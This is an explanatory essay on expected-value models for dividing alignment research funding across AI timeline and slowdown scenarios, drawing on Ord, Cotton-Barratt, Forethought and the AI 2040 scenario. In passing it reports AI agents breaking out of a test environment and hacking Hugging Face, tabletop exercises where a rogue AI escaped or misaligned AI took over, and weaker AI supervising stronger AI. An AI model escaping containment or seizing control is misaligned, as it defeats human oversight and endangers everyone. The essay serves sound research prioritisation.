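# Expected-value models for dividing alignment research effort across AI timeline and slowdown scenarios

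## What a scenario-weighted model calculates

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. They work on different research agendas, or lines of work with a shared aim and method. Some build safeguards for systems that companies already sell or soon will. Others work on interpretability, studying a model's internal computations to find out why it behaves as it does. Others work on theory that might take a decade or more to become useful. Money and trained people are limited, so funders, laboratories and individual researchers have to choose among these agendas.

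The best way to divide alignment research effort depends on how AI develops, and nobody knows in advance when AI will reach key capabilities or whether governments or companies will hold development back. Forecasters use "timelines" to mean a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated capability, such as doing all AI research and development without people. A slowdown is a period in which frontier AI development runs well below the technically possible pace, and a pause is a slowdown to near zero. The harm at issue is usually AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future.

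Alignment research that is useful in one scenario may be nearly worthless in another. A theory that needs fifteen years to mature won't help people who face powerful AI systems in three, and a filter for today's chatbots may not work on whatever engineers build after a long pause. In a scenario-weighted expected-value model, the modeller lists the ways AI development might go, gives each a probability, estimates what each research agenda would achieve in each case, and calculates each agenda's probability-weighted average.

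### The formula

For a research agenda *i*, the expected value is

**EV(i) = Σₛ p(s) × v(i, s)**

where *s* runs over the scenarios, p(s) is the probability of scenario *s*, and v(i, s) is the conditional payoff, meaning what a unit of work on agenda *i* achieves if scenario *s* occurs. The scenarios have to exclude one another and together cover every case under consideration, so that the probabilities add up to one. The payoff is already an average over everything that remains uncertain inside a scenario. A payoff of 1.0 might stand for a sure gain of 1.0 or for a one-in-ten chance of a gain of 10, and the formula treats them alike.

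Any unit will do for v as long as all the agendas share it. The obvious choice is the reduction in the probability of AI takeover per dollar or per researcher-year. Choosing between dollars and researcher-years can change the ranking. Suppose a theorist and an interpretability researcher would each avert the same amount of risk in a year. Each costs $200,000 in salary, and the interpretability researcher also needs $400,000 of computing. They tie per researcher-year, but the theorist averts three times as much risk per dollar. A foundation with plenty of money and few good applicants should probably count in researcher-years, and one in the opposite position should count in dollars.

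A model can rank research agendas without an absolute figure for the risk each one averts, because the unit of risk cancels in the ratio between them. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares only different kinds of work on existential risks, which are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. Cotton-Barratt limited the comparison because he saw no good way to trade existential risk against ordinary goods. A donor therefore cannot use the result to judge whether alignment research is better than, say, malaria nets.

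The term v should be marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or labour, rather than the average, because a funder can't change how past money was spent. An agenda that has absorbed $100 million and cut takeover risk by one percentage point has averaged 0.01 points per million dollars. If the first $20 million produced nearly all of that reduction, the next million will achieve almost nothing, and an untried agenda could be a better use of it, however good the average looks.

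### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. The three scenarios are no slowdown (probability 0.60), a slowdown of months (0.25) and a pause of years (0.15). A funder is weighing near-term safeguards, interpretability and long-horizon theory. Payoffs are per unit of money, on a scale where near-term safeguards with no slowdown have a payoff of 1.0.

| Agenda | No slowdown | Slowdown of months | Pause of years | Expected value |
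|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term safeguards | 0.60 × 1.0 = 0.600 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.200 | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 | 0.845 |
| Interpretability | 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.240 | 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.250 | 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.150 | 0.640 |
| Long-horizon theory | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 | 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 | 0.15 × 3.0 = 0.450 | 0.555 |

Across all the scenarios, near-term safeguards have the highest expected value, about a third more than interpretability and about half more than theory. A funder who planned only for the most likely scenario, no slowdown, would see much larger gaps. In that scenario, a unit of money does twenty times as much good in safeguards as in theory (1.0 against 0.05).

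The totals also differ in how much they depend on a single estimate. Theory gets 81% of its expected value from the pause of years, which has a 15% chance of happening, so its total depends mostly on the payoff estimate of 3.0 for that scenario. Cutting that estimate to 1.5 would lower theory's total to 0.33 and leave the other two totals unchanged. Interpretability gets its value fairly evenly from all three scenarios, so an error in any single payoff would affect its total less.

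The payoffs measure the value of the next unit of money, which usually falls as an agenda receives more funding, so a total of 0.845 doesn't justify giving safeguards the whole budget. The ranking also depends on the scenario probabilities, and theory overtakes safeguards once the pause becomes likely enough. The probability at which two agendas have equal totals is their break-even probability.

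The formula also takes the scenario probabilities as given, so it suits uncertainties that a funder can adapt to but cannot or does not want to change. Cotton-Barratt (2017) made this distinction in *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a set of slides from a talk. He proposed that a variable is worth trying to change if people can significantly affect it, it matters a good deal to the outcome, and they know which direction is good. He considered the amount of well-directed safety work a good target and timelines a bad one. Variables that nobody is trying to change still matter if a different value would call for different work, and his example was a fifty-year versus a five-year timeline. The invented example meets this condition because the research area with the highest payoff differs in each scenario (interpretability leads in the slowdown of months, theory in the pause). If safeguards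 had the highest payoff in all three scenarios, even an accurate forecast of slowdowns could not change the funder's choice.

### Where the method came from

A small circle in Oxford produced the earliest versions in 2014 and 2015, and these dealt with timing. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when in the coming decades people should do different kinds of risk-reducing work. His case for waiting rests on what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that people see a threat less clearly the further off it is. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might later learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done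 later.

Ord weighed this against several reasons for acting early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it happens. Education, better organisation and political influence bring benefits for longer when acquired early. Labour can also produce more labour, through investment or recruitment, and Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building could yield a hundred later hours. He was less confident about a further reason, which he called serial depth. Some research has to proceed in stages, and extra people cannot shorten the calendar time it needs, so work on a problem with enough stages has to start early.

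Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leaving most of the research on specific risks to later decades. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or give the field academic standing. The advice depended on AI timelines, for which he cited a survey of 174 experts. Their median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers in the field, which left 25 to 35 years for most of the risk to arrive. He gave no probability to a much earlier arrival, and the decade he was planning for ended in 2024.

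Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report supplies that missing probability. He divided the future into "AI soon", meaning roughly human-level general AI within twenty years, and "AI later", meaning twenty to seventy years away. He accepted that AI later was much more likely, but argued that many people will have the chance to work on a risk that arrives in fifty years, while only people working now can address one that arrives in five or ten. Present work is therefore a larger share of all the work an early risk will ever receive. He also suspected that researchers avoid early scenarios partly because they don't want to look foolish. Someone who spends twenty years of their career on a possibility with a 1% chance will look foolish 99 times in 100, even if the bet was sound.

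The report turns this into a ratio. Writing S for the AI-soon problem and L for the AI-later problem, Cotton-Barratt sets the value of extra work on either equal to the probability of facing it times the chance that a marginal unit of work solves it. He assumes that this chance shrinks in proportion to the total resources the problem will eventually receive, which gives

**v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)**

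Here n measures how relevant present work will turn out to be, which accounts for nearsightedness, and r is the total work that each problem will attract if people end up facing it. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the values. Eight people gave a median of 0.22 for the probability ratio after a discussion. Relevance and resources each received five estimates, made without discussion, with medians of 1.5 and 10. The product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on AI soon was worth about three times as much as one on AI later, even though AI soon was less than a quarter as likely.

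That calculation leaves out Ord's strongest argument, that early work attracts later work. Cotton-Barratt built another model at the opposite extreme, in which a 1% boost to all the work ever done on a problem remains a 1% boost until people need the solution. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that AI later had received three times as much as AI soon. On this model, work on AI soon is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on AI later, which makes work on AI later about 1.5 times as valuable.

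Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two outputs and was reluctant to take either at face value. His caution is justified because the inputs varied widely, with resource estimates running from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest answer to each question in the direct-value model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153, though no single respondent necessarily gave either set of answers. He noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could turn a clear preference for soon-focused work into a clear preference for later-focused work. He was more confident that the two kinds of work have broadly similar value, with neither ahead by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often beat a typical one in the other.

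A footnote in the report warns that what matters is the ratio of the expected values, not the expected value of the ratio. This applies to any model of this sort. Suppose someone thinks soon-focused work is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as later-focused work or a tenth as much. The average ratio of soon-focused to later-focused value is 5.05, which favours soon-focused work, but the average of the inverse ratio is also 5.05, which favours later-focused work.

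Cotton-Barratt's comparison is a special case of the general formula, with two scenarios and two agendas, each of which has value only in its own scenario. This simplification is convenient, but it can change how agendas rank. If each agenda in the invented example had value only in the scenario where it leads, the totals would be 0.60 for safeguards, 0.25 for interpretability and 0.45 for theory, and theory would move up to second place. Interpretability ranks higher in the example as given because it also has value in scenarios that suit other agendas better.

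### The Global Priorities Project's proposal

Cotton-Barratt ended his 2015 report by suggesting that better estimates of the parameters might be worth paying for. That same year the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group he worked with, applied for a grant to produce them from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The proposal's abstract describes a model of how cost-effective extra resources for AI safety would be. It starts from the premise that the best work depends on when human-level AI arrives, what architecture it uses, and whether the first such system is soon superseded. The model would account for uncertainty about these scenarios and about the work aimed at them, and for diminishing returns.

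The applicants planned to put much of their effort into the inputs. They would take timelines from existing forecasts, and measure nearsightedness by checking how well people in the past had predicted which measures would help against a coming challenge. For the remaining inputs, they would use expert elicitation, the systematic questioning of specialists for their probabilities. They would then combine the inputs in a joint probability distribution, which records how the uncertainties are related. For instance, AI that arrives within five years is more likely to resemble current systems than AI that arrives in fifty. Finally, they would make recommendations to AI safety researchers and policymakers.

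The proposal won funding, and the Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, lists a recommended $119,670 with Cotton-Barratt as primary investigator. Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reproduces the institute's announcement of 1 July 2015, which named 37 winning teams out of nearly 300 applicants. The teams were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy over up to three years.

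The results fell short of the plan. According to *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016), by September 2016 Cotton-Barratt had presented ideas at a one-day workshop in Oxford that June and developed informal models of the parameters likely to matter most. He had also concluded that the scenarios should be further divided by whether a single actor uses AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. With Ord and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, he drafted three topic outlines for a new research centre on AI strategy. The Global Priorities Project ended that year, when it merged into the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism's Fundamentals Research team, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's history.

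Cotton-Barratt's January 2017 talk has the same title as the grant, and on an early slide he promised to "focus on framing, not answers". The talk ends with a rule that the ratio of the value of two pieces of work equals the odds ratio of their scenarios times their leverage ratio. Leverage is the expected impact of a unit of work in a scenario, before accounting for how likely that scenario is. Meanwhile, his colleague Max Dalton built a mathematical model of how extra money and people turn into progress on a safety problem. *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, a Future of Life Institute interview with Cotton-Barratt, describes the model as fitting technical projects better than strategic ones because technical work gives clearer feedback. *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, May 2017) addresses the narrower question of how returns fall as funding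 grows.

These are components of the promised model. The finished work, with its joint distribution and recommendations, does not appear on the institute's page about the project. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) credits no paper to this grant, though its list of grantee publications stops at the end of 2016. The closest numbers to those the proposal aimed to produce are still the few estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected from his colleagues for the 2015 report.

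## Choosing scenarios and giving them probabilities

Cotton-Barratt's 2015 comparison divided scenarios only by whether AI arrives soon or later. The reason for a late arrival also affects what researchers can do. AI might arrive in 2045 because the engineering was hard, or because governments spent fifteen years holding back systems that companies could have built in 2030. A slowdown could give alignment researchers those fifteen years to study systems close to the dangerous ones, whereas if the engineering was hard, they might not see such systems until shortly before 2045. A model for comparing research agendas therefore needs scenarios for slowdowns as well as dates, and a probability for each combination.

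### What makes a set of scenarios usable

If scenarios overlap, the model counts some futures twice. Suppose a modeller lists "AI before 2030" at 30% and "AI with no slowdown" at 70%. A future where AI arrives before 2030 with no slowdown then enters every agenda's total twice. If the list leaves out a scenario, an agenda that would help mainly in that scenario gets no credit for it.

*AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, includes five policy options for a US president in the late 2020s. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, described them that August on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Plan D is to race at full speed. Plan C gives up a few months of speed for safety while keeping the US ahead of China, whose companies trail by about six months. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from strict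 export controls to sabotage. Plan A is a verified deal with China to slow down together, and Plan S shuts frontier development down.

Kokotajlo said that the five plans leave out some options, such as the US slowing down on its own and hoping that China follows. One plan can also follow another. His group has run about a hundred tabletop exercises in which players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. Leaders in these exercises often race until an alarming incident, then try to shut everything down. That scenario starts as Plan D and becomes something like Plan S, so a modeller who sorts scenarios by policy has to decide which label applies.

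Sorting scenarios by a single quantity avoids overlaps and gaps. A modeller could use the delay between the date when AI could have reached a milestone and the date when it does. Every future has exactly one such delay, so it falls into exactly one band, such as no delay, less than a year, one to five years or more than five years. But futures in the same band can have different causes of delay. A treaty and a war that destroys chip factories could both delay AI by six years, and research on how to verify a treaty would be useful only if the cause were a treaty.

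The list also has to be short, because someone must judge a payoff for every agenda in every scenario. Four bands of delay and four of arrival date give sixteen combinations, so three agendas would need forty-eight payoffs. Estimates can also vary widely between people. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues differed by a factor of about twenty on a single input. A scenario is worth splitting only if that would substantially change some agenda's payoff. By that test, a modeller might even sort futures by when the most important decisions are made instead of by when AI arrives.

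### Ord's case for a broad range of dates

Ord's advice in 2014 relied on a survey median of 2040, but he has since argued against planning around any single date. He thinks the right response to lasting disagreement among well-informed people from different fields is a broad probability distribution. Anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that they see more clearly than most of the others.

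Individual experts' forecasts are broad too. Ord cites a forecast by Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord divides this distribution by US presidential term. He puts 28% on the term that ends in January 2029, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Terms are a sensible unit because much besides the president may change between them. Ord expects that by 2035 different companies could be in the lead with different core technology, China might have its own advanced chip industry, and unemployment from AI might have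 changed what regulation the public will accept.

He warns officials not to use the uncertainty as a reason to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as though it won't. He also warns them against waiting for better evidence, which probably won't arrive before the events happen.

This is a good argument against narrow ranges, but it doesn't determine the weights within a broad one. Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He defines his milestone loosely, as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, while Kokotajlo gives his own milestone a 63% chance of arriving before January 2033. The milestones and periods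 differ, but a funder who used Kokotajlo's numbers would still give early scenarios far more weight than one who used Ord's. Ord suggests blending several experts' distributions as a reasonable start.

### What the published dates assume

Forecasters often use similar words for different milestones, so a modeller has to check what each forecast refers to before combining them. Kokotajlo gave a median of the end of 2028 for fully automated AI R&D in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview. His median was 2027 when he began writing AI 2027, his group's earlier scenario of an uncontrolled race, 2028 when the scenario came out, 2030 towards the end of 2025, and 2028 again by August 2026. Thomas Larsen, who led the work on the newer scenario, has a median of 2030 for superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything.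 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has put the full automation of remote work at 2045.

The AI Futures Project's dates are also for AI development that goes as fast as is technically feasible. A modeller who copies them into the formula without adjusting them leaves out slowdowns, however broad the distribution is.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks people when an event will actually happen. Forecasters who expect a pause should already have chosen a later date to allow for it, so adding a slowdown to a Metaculus date would count it twice. Over one five-year period, the site's average forecast for artificial general intelligence went from about fifty years away to about five. Some of that change could in principle reflect views about regulation, but a reader can't separate those from views about technology using the date alone.

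### How a slowdown and a date depend on each other

In the AI 2040 scenario, a 2029 deal between the US and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI 2040 presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that recommending a good policy is worthwhile even if the audience probably won't listen. He told 80,000 Hours that readers should by default treat everything except the main recommendations as the group's prediction of what would happen if governments adopted them. The year 2040 is therefore an estimate of when superintelligence would arrive given a slowdown, not evidence that a slowdown will happen.

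The two parts belong in different places in the model:

**p(slowdown and date) = p(slowdown) × p(date | slowdown)**

The bar means "given". Replacing "slowdown" with "no slowdown" in the product gives the probabilities for the other futures. Multiplying by an unadjusted p(date) would be correct only if slowdowns and dates were independent, and they aren't if the slowdown works. A model that made this mistake would put probability on futures in which governments agree to a ten-year delay and superintelligence still arrives on the original schedule.

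AI timelines also affect the chance of a slowdown. Kokotajlo's median forecast implies a 50% chance that companies will fully automate AI R&D before 2029, when the deal in the scenario begins. He said this is one reason he now wishes the scenario had shown the US regulating its own companies before approaching China, since breakthroughs could come before negotiations finish. Fast progress can also prompt a slowdown. In three or four of the tabletop exercises, a rogue AI's escape led to an international agreement to shut down AI development and rebuild it slowly, though the games ran out of time before the players saw the outcome. The designers chose the starting conditions, so these counts can't serve as probabilities in a model, but the games show a plausible link between fast progress and a slowdown that a model with fixed, independent probabilities would miss.

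### Putting numbers on a slowdown

Published probabilities of a slowdown seem much rarer than published timelines. The scenario puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. On the Lawfare podcast, the host, Kevin Frazier, read out more specific figures that he attributed to Kokotajlo: 18% for Plan A, up from 15%, and 20% for Plan D, down from 30%. Kokotajlo neither confirmed nor disputed them. These figures leave 62% for everything else, including both a slowdown of a few months and a total shutdown, so they give little help to a modeller who needs the probability of a long delay.

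The following example combines Kokotajlo's timeline distribution by presidential term with the 18% probability of Plan A, and treats every other future as one without a slowdown. It assumes that the deal can't begin before January 2029 and that it delays AI by ten years. The distribution gives a 72% chance that AI has not arrived by January 2029. For the deal to have an overall probability of 18%, its probability in those remaining futures must be 0.18 / 0.72, or 25%.

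| AI arrives | As fast as feasible | No deal | Deal | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 0.28 | 0.280 | 0 | 0.280 |
| 2029 to January 2033 | 0.35 | 0.263 | 0 | 0.263 |
| 2033 to January 2037 | 0.13 | 0.098 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Later | 0.24 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.360 |

The chance of arrival after January 2037 rises from 24% to 36%, and half of that 36% comes from futures with a deal. The dates for futures without a deal also need adjusting, because these include every future in which AI arrives too early for a deal. Given no deal, the chance that AI arrives before 2029 is 0.28 / 0.82, or 34%, up from 28% in the original forecast. A modeller who used the original dates for the no-slowdown scenarios would therefore place AI's arrival too late.

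The example simplifies the delay, because Kokotajlo's percentages are for expert-level AI while the scenario's ten-year delay applies to superintelligence. Under Plan A, development stops completely for about six months in 2029 while the two countries set up their inspection systems. AI matches top human professionals in nearly every field by 2035, and governments then hold it at about that level while researchers work on alignment. A slowdown can therefore delay one milestone by ten years and another by much less, so a modeller has to choose the milestone that matters for the research.

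The length of the delay is uncertain as well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, sets out why a deal can't last indefinitely:

- The agreement may collapse. The US–Russian nuclear treaties START and New START held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Each side might hide about 1.5% of its AI chips from inspectors. The scenario's authors calculate that a secret project on that scale would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.
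- Chips and algorithms keep improving, until a small laboratory could train a dangerous system that no inspector would find.

These limits point to a slowdown of one or two decades. The post also describes the 2040 date as chosen partly for narrative flow, because by then aligned AI systems would be in charge of the most dangerous decisions and could take until 2100 if they needed to. One commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement gave a longer estimate, guessing that restricting the supply of computing power, while letting algorithms improve, would in many cases gain 15 to 30 years.

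The distribution of dates depends on whether a slowdown deal holds or collapses. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. If chip production continued during a deal that then collapsed, the race would resume at a higher speed than before. Plan A includes kill switches in new data centres for this reason. A modeller who doubts that governments would use them should split the slowdown into two branches and put much of the probability in the collapse branch on dates soon after the collapse. Kokotajlo recalled roughly two exercises in which a new administration ended the restrictions, development sped up again and misaligned AI took over.

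### Whether a company's pause counts

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own training in 2026, for weeks at a time. A few weeks is a very short delay compared with forecasts whose 80% intervals span decades, and it would move almost no arrival date from one presidential term to another. The frontier may be delayed even less. If the leading company stops for four weeks while a rival two weeks behind continues, the most advanced system available arrives at most two weeks late.

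Kokotajlo distinguishes a rule that limits the pace of AI directly from a safety requirement that slows companies down as a side effect, but his group's plans treat the two as one category. That seems right for dividing research effort, since researchers get the same extra time either way. The extra time matters if it is long enough to change what an agenda can achieve. Four extra weeks might let an engineering team fix a monitoring system, but they would add almost nothing to an interpretability project that needs two years.

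The pauses are better treated as evidence about the probability of a longer slowdown than as a separate slowdown scenario. They show that companies will sometimes stop work they could have continued. They are weaker evidence about whether governments would enforce a stop lasting years, or whether companies would accept one while a competitor kept going.

### When effort changes the probability

The basic formula treats the probability of a slowdown as fixed, but some people who work on AI policy object that political will can be changed. The head of a think tank that briefs European policymakers has argued that comparing plans by how much political will they require ignores this. In this view, the obstacle is that most of the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs decide AI policy have never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI. One meeting changes little, so independent groups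 need to meet with them many times, and the field has far more researchers than advocates. The think tank head works in advocacy and admits to a stake in the conclusion.

The objection is, in effect, that political will passes Cotton-Barratt's 2017 test for variables worth trying to change. If so, the probability of a slowdown depends partly on how funders spend their money, and a model that treats that probability as fixed will never favor spending anything to change it.

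A model can include the effect by adding advocacy as another use of money. Write p for the probability of a slowdown, and R for the risk of AI takeover in each case:

**Total risk = p × R(slowdown) + (1 − p) × R(no slowdown)**

Research lowers one or both of the R terms, and its value is the probability-weighted average from the basic formula. Advocacy changes p. If it raises p by a small amount Δp, it lowers total risk by

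**Δp × [R(no slowdown) − R(slowdown)]**

Unlike ranking research agendas, this requires the level of risk in both scenarios. Kokotajlo's views give a rough idea of how much the risk differs. He told 80,000 Hours that loss of control is more likely than not under current race conditions, and cited roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. If we treat loss of control and total catastrophe as the same outcome, the gap is at least 35 percentage points.

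Suppose that $10 million of advocacy would raise the probability of a slowdown from 18% to 18.5%. If risk is 35 points lower with a slowdown than without one, the advocacy would lower total risk by 0.175 points. Suppose also that the same money spent on safeguards research would lower risk by 0.15 points without a slowdown and by 0.05 points with one. The research would then lower expected risk by 0.82 × 0.15 + 0.18 × 0.05, or 0.132 points, which is less than the advocacy would. If the gap were only 20 points, the advocacy would lower risk by 0.10 points, and the research would be the better choice. The spending and its effects are invented, and the half-point effect of advocacy is the hardest of them to estimate because it is difficult to tell which meetings changed a government's mind.

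The gap in risk may overstate the value of advocacy. A government competent enough to negotiate and enforce Plan A would probably handle AI better than average even without a deal, so some of the gap comes from the government's competence, not the slowdown. Campaigning may also do harm by locking in bad rules or alarming people who then race harder, in which case Δp could be negative.

Events may change the probability of a slowdown more than any campaign does. Frazier attributed Kokotajlo's shift towards Plan A to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident apparently added three percentage points to Plan A and took ten off Plan D. The think-tank head replies that officials act on a crisis only if someone has already explained what it would mean. If so, the effects of advocacy and incidents multiply,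 and a model should apply the effect of advocacy to the probability of a slowdown after an incident, not to the overall probability.

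## Whether safety work counts for more if advanced AI arrives soon

An unlikely scenario can deserve more effort than a likely one if work aimed at it has more leverage, meaning more expected impact given that the scenario occurs. If advanced AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late, work aimed at the early scenario has more expected impact only if its leverage is more than four times that of work aimed at the late one.

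Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, sets probabilities aside and compares leverage across three dates for fully automated AI R&D: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Delaney writes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can influence. His post gives four reasons to act on shorter timelines and five to act on longer ones. Growth and risk are used to argue for both, so the choice depends heavily on how fast the field will grow and how dangerous each scenario is.

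### Growth of the field

The usual argument for prioritizing short timelines is that safety work is more neglected in them. Cotton-Barratt argues that present work is a larger share of all safety work if AI arrives early. His 2015 model assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total work, so doubling the total halves the value of the next unit of work.

The size of the effect depends on how fast the field grows. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If all alignment work grew at that rate, the total done by the end of 2035 would be about 2 to 6 times the total done by the end of 2027. On the logarithmic model, a unit of work done today would then be worth 2 to 6 times as much if AI R&D became fully automated in 2027 rather than 2035, and 6 to 56 times as much if it did so in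 2027 rather than 2045. These ranges are wide because small differences in growth compound, and they exclude any government programme that might start in the meantime.

But donors who wait can also invest their money. Suppose a donor has $10 million in a fund that grows by 10% a year, and the field grows at the same rate. After eight years, the donor has $21 million, but each dollar does a bit less than half as much good because the field is slightly more than twice as large, so the two effects cancel out. Neglectedness therefore favours short timelines mainly for resources that people can't store, such as an experienced researcher's working time in 2027.

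Many people in AI safety are early in their careers, so Delaney expects them to be more senior and influential if AI arrives late. Whether their work would then count for more depends on how fast the field grows. Someone whose yearly impact triples by 2035 would contribute a larger share of the field's work if the field doubles, but a smaller share if it grows sixfold.

In his 2014 essay, Ord expected a movement to grow quickly until it had recruited the people who were easiest to reach, and then level off. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. A funder who saves for 2040 should allow for the chance that the community won't be there to spend the money well.

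Under 2027 timelines, Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich, thanks to its investments in AI companies, but short of people. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well with no time to start organisations or train staff. With more time, they could increase spending gradually and could hire large numbers of AI systems that do human-level research under human control. Forethought concludes that work to reduce takeover risk probably has its highest leverage on timelines of two to ten years. It advises researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on the early end of that range, and funders to focus on dates nearer 2035.

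### How well people can predict what will help

Safety work aimed at early AI can be more specific. If AI R&D becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably be responsible, and its systems will probably resemble current ones. By 2045, China and the US may be equally likely to lead, after a slump in AI investment or a change in technical methods. A safety technique designed for today's language models has a good chance of working on the systems of 2027 and a much lower chance on those of 2045.

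People disagree about how strong Ord's nearsightedness argument is. Cotton-Barratt collected five estimates of how relevant present work is to early AI compared with late AI. They ranged from 0.5 to 3, so one of his colleagues thought present work was only half as relevant to early AI.

Nearsightedness also affects some kinds of work much more than others. Ord argued that it has little effect on the value of money, political influence and committed supporters, because people can later direct these at whatever turns out to matter. Poor foresight is therefore a reason to prefer general resources to specialised research when preparing for late scenarios, but it doesn't show that preparing for them is a mistake.

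### High risk can favour either side

Delaney lists two opposing arguments based on risk. One, which he calls firefighting, is that if the overall chance of catastrophe is fairly low, most of it probably comes from unusually short timelines, so people who want to prevent catastrophe should focus on those. He suggests that the median catastrophe might happen on a timeline at about the 20th percentile.

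As an illustration with invented risk levels, suppose AI has a 28% chance of arriving before 2029, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, and that the risk of takeover is 40% if it does and 10% otherwise. Early arrival then contributes 11.2 percentage points of risk and later arrival contributes 7.2, so early arrival accounts for more than 60% of the total risk.

The opposite argument, which Delaney calls "playing to your outs", is for people who think catastrophe is very likely. The phrase comes from card games, where a losing player assumes they will draw the card that could save them and plays accordingly. If humanity survives mainly in scenarios where AI arrives late, safety work may achieve the most in those scenarios.

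Delaney links this argument to the logistic success curve, an S-shaped curve that also explains the firefighting argument. Let x stand for how well prepared the world is compared with the difficulty of the problem. The chance of avoiding takeover is

**P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)**

and a small improvement in preparation raises that chance at the rate P × (1 − P). This rate is highest when P is 50% and close to zero when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The following table uses invented chances of success for two observers with different views of the danger.

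| Observer | P if AI arrives soon | P if AI arrives late | P × (1 − P), soon | P × (1 − P), late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 95% | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| Pessimist | 2% | 30% | 0.020 | 0.210 |

For the optimist, a given improvement in preparation achieves five times as much in the early scenario, because the late one will probably go well anyway. For the pessimist, it achieves about eleven times as much in the late scenario.

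The pessimist's calculation leaves out neglectedness. If the field grows by 25% a year, it will have done six times as much work by 2035 as by 2027, and one more unit of work will improve preparation by only a sixth as much. That reduces the late scenario's advantage from eleven times to a bit less than two. If the pessimist put the chance of success in the early scenario at 5% instead of 2%, the early scenario would have about a third more leverage. Playing to your outs therefore makes sense only if success is extremely unlikely in early scenarios and much likelier in late ones. Someone who puts the chance of success at 2% in both has no reason to favour the late one.

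Forethought thinks that overall, risk is probably lower on longer timelines, though this is also open to question. With more time, more people and money will go into safety, and relevant fields such as cybersecurity will have advanced. AI progress after the full automation of AI R&D will also probably be slower. Many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones, and they work less well if capabilities jump quickly. However, current methods may be unusually safe. Companies train today's models on huge amounts of human writing, which gives the models a detailed grasp of human values before further training shapes their behaviour. An AI trained from scratch to win strategy games would have no such grounding. If late AI comes from very different methods, it could be more dangerous than early AI.

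### Switching later, and work that can't wait

Delaney's argument from option value is that people who prepare for AI in 2028 can turn to longer-term work in 2029 if it doesn't come, whereas people who prepare for 2040 have no second chance if it comes in 2028. The argument works well for tasks that researchers can easily postpone, such as designing safeguards for a type of AI that nobody has built yet. People who do short-term work also remain useful afterwards, because a research community formed around one problem can move to another.

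In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that a large body of work premised on AI arriving soon could look silly if it didn't, making it harder to get attention for the more likely late scenario. He thought people could guard against this. Researchers can do so by stating the probability honestly, since a 20% chance of early AI justifies a lot of preparation without being a prediction that AI will arrive early.

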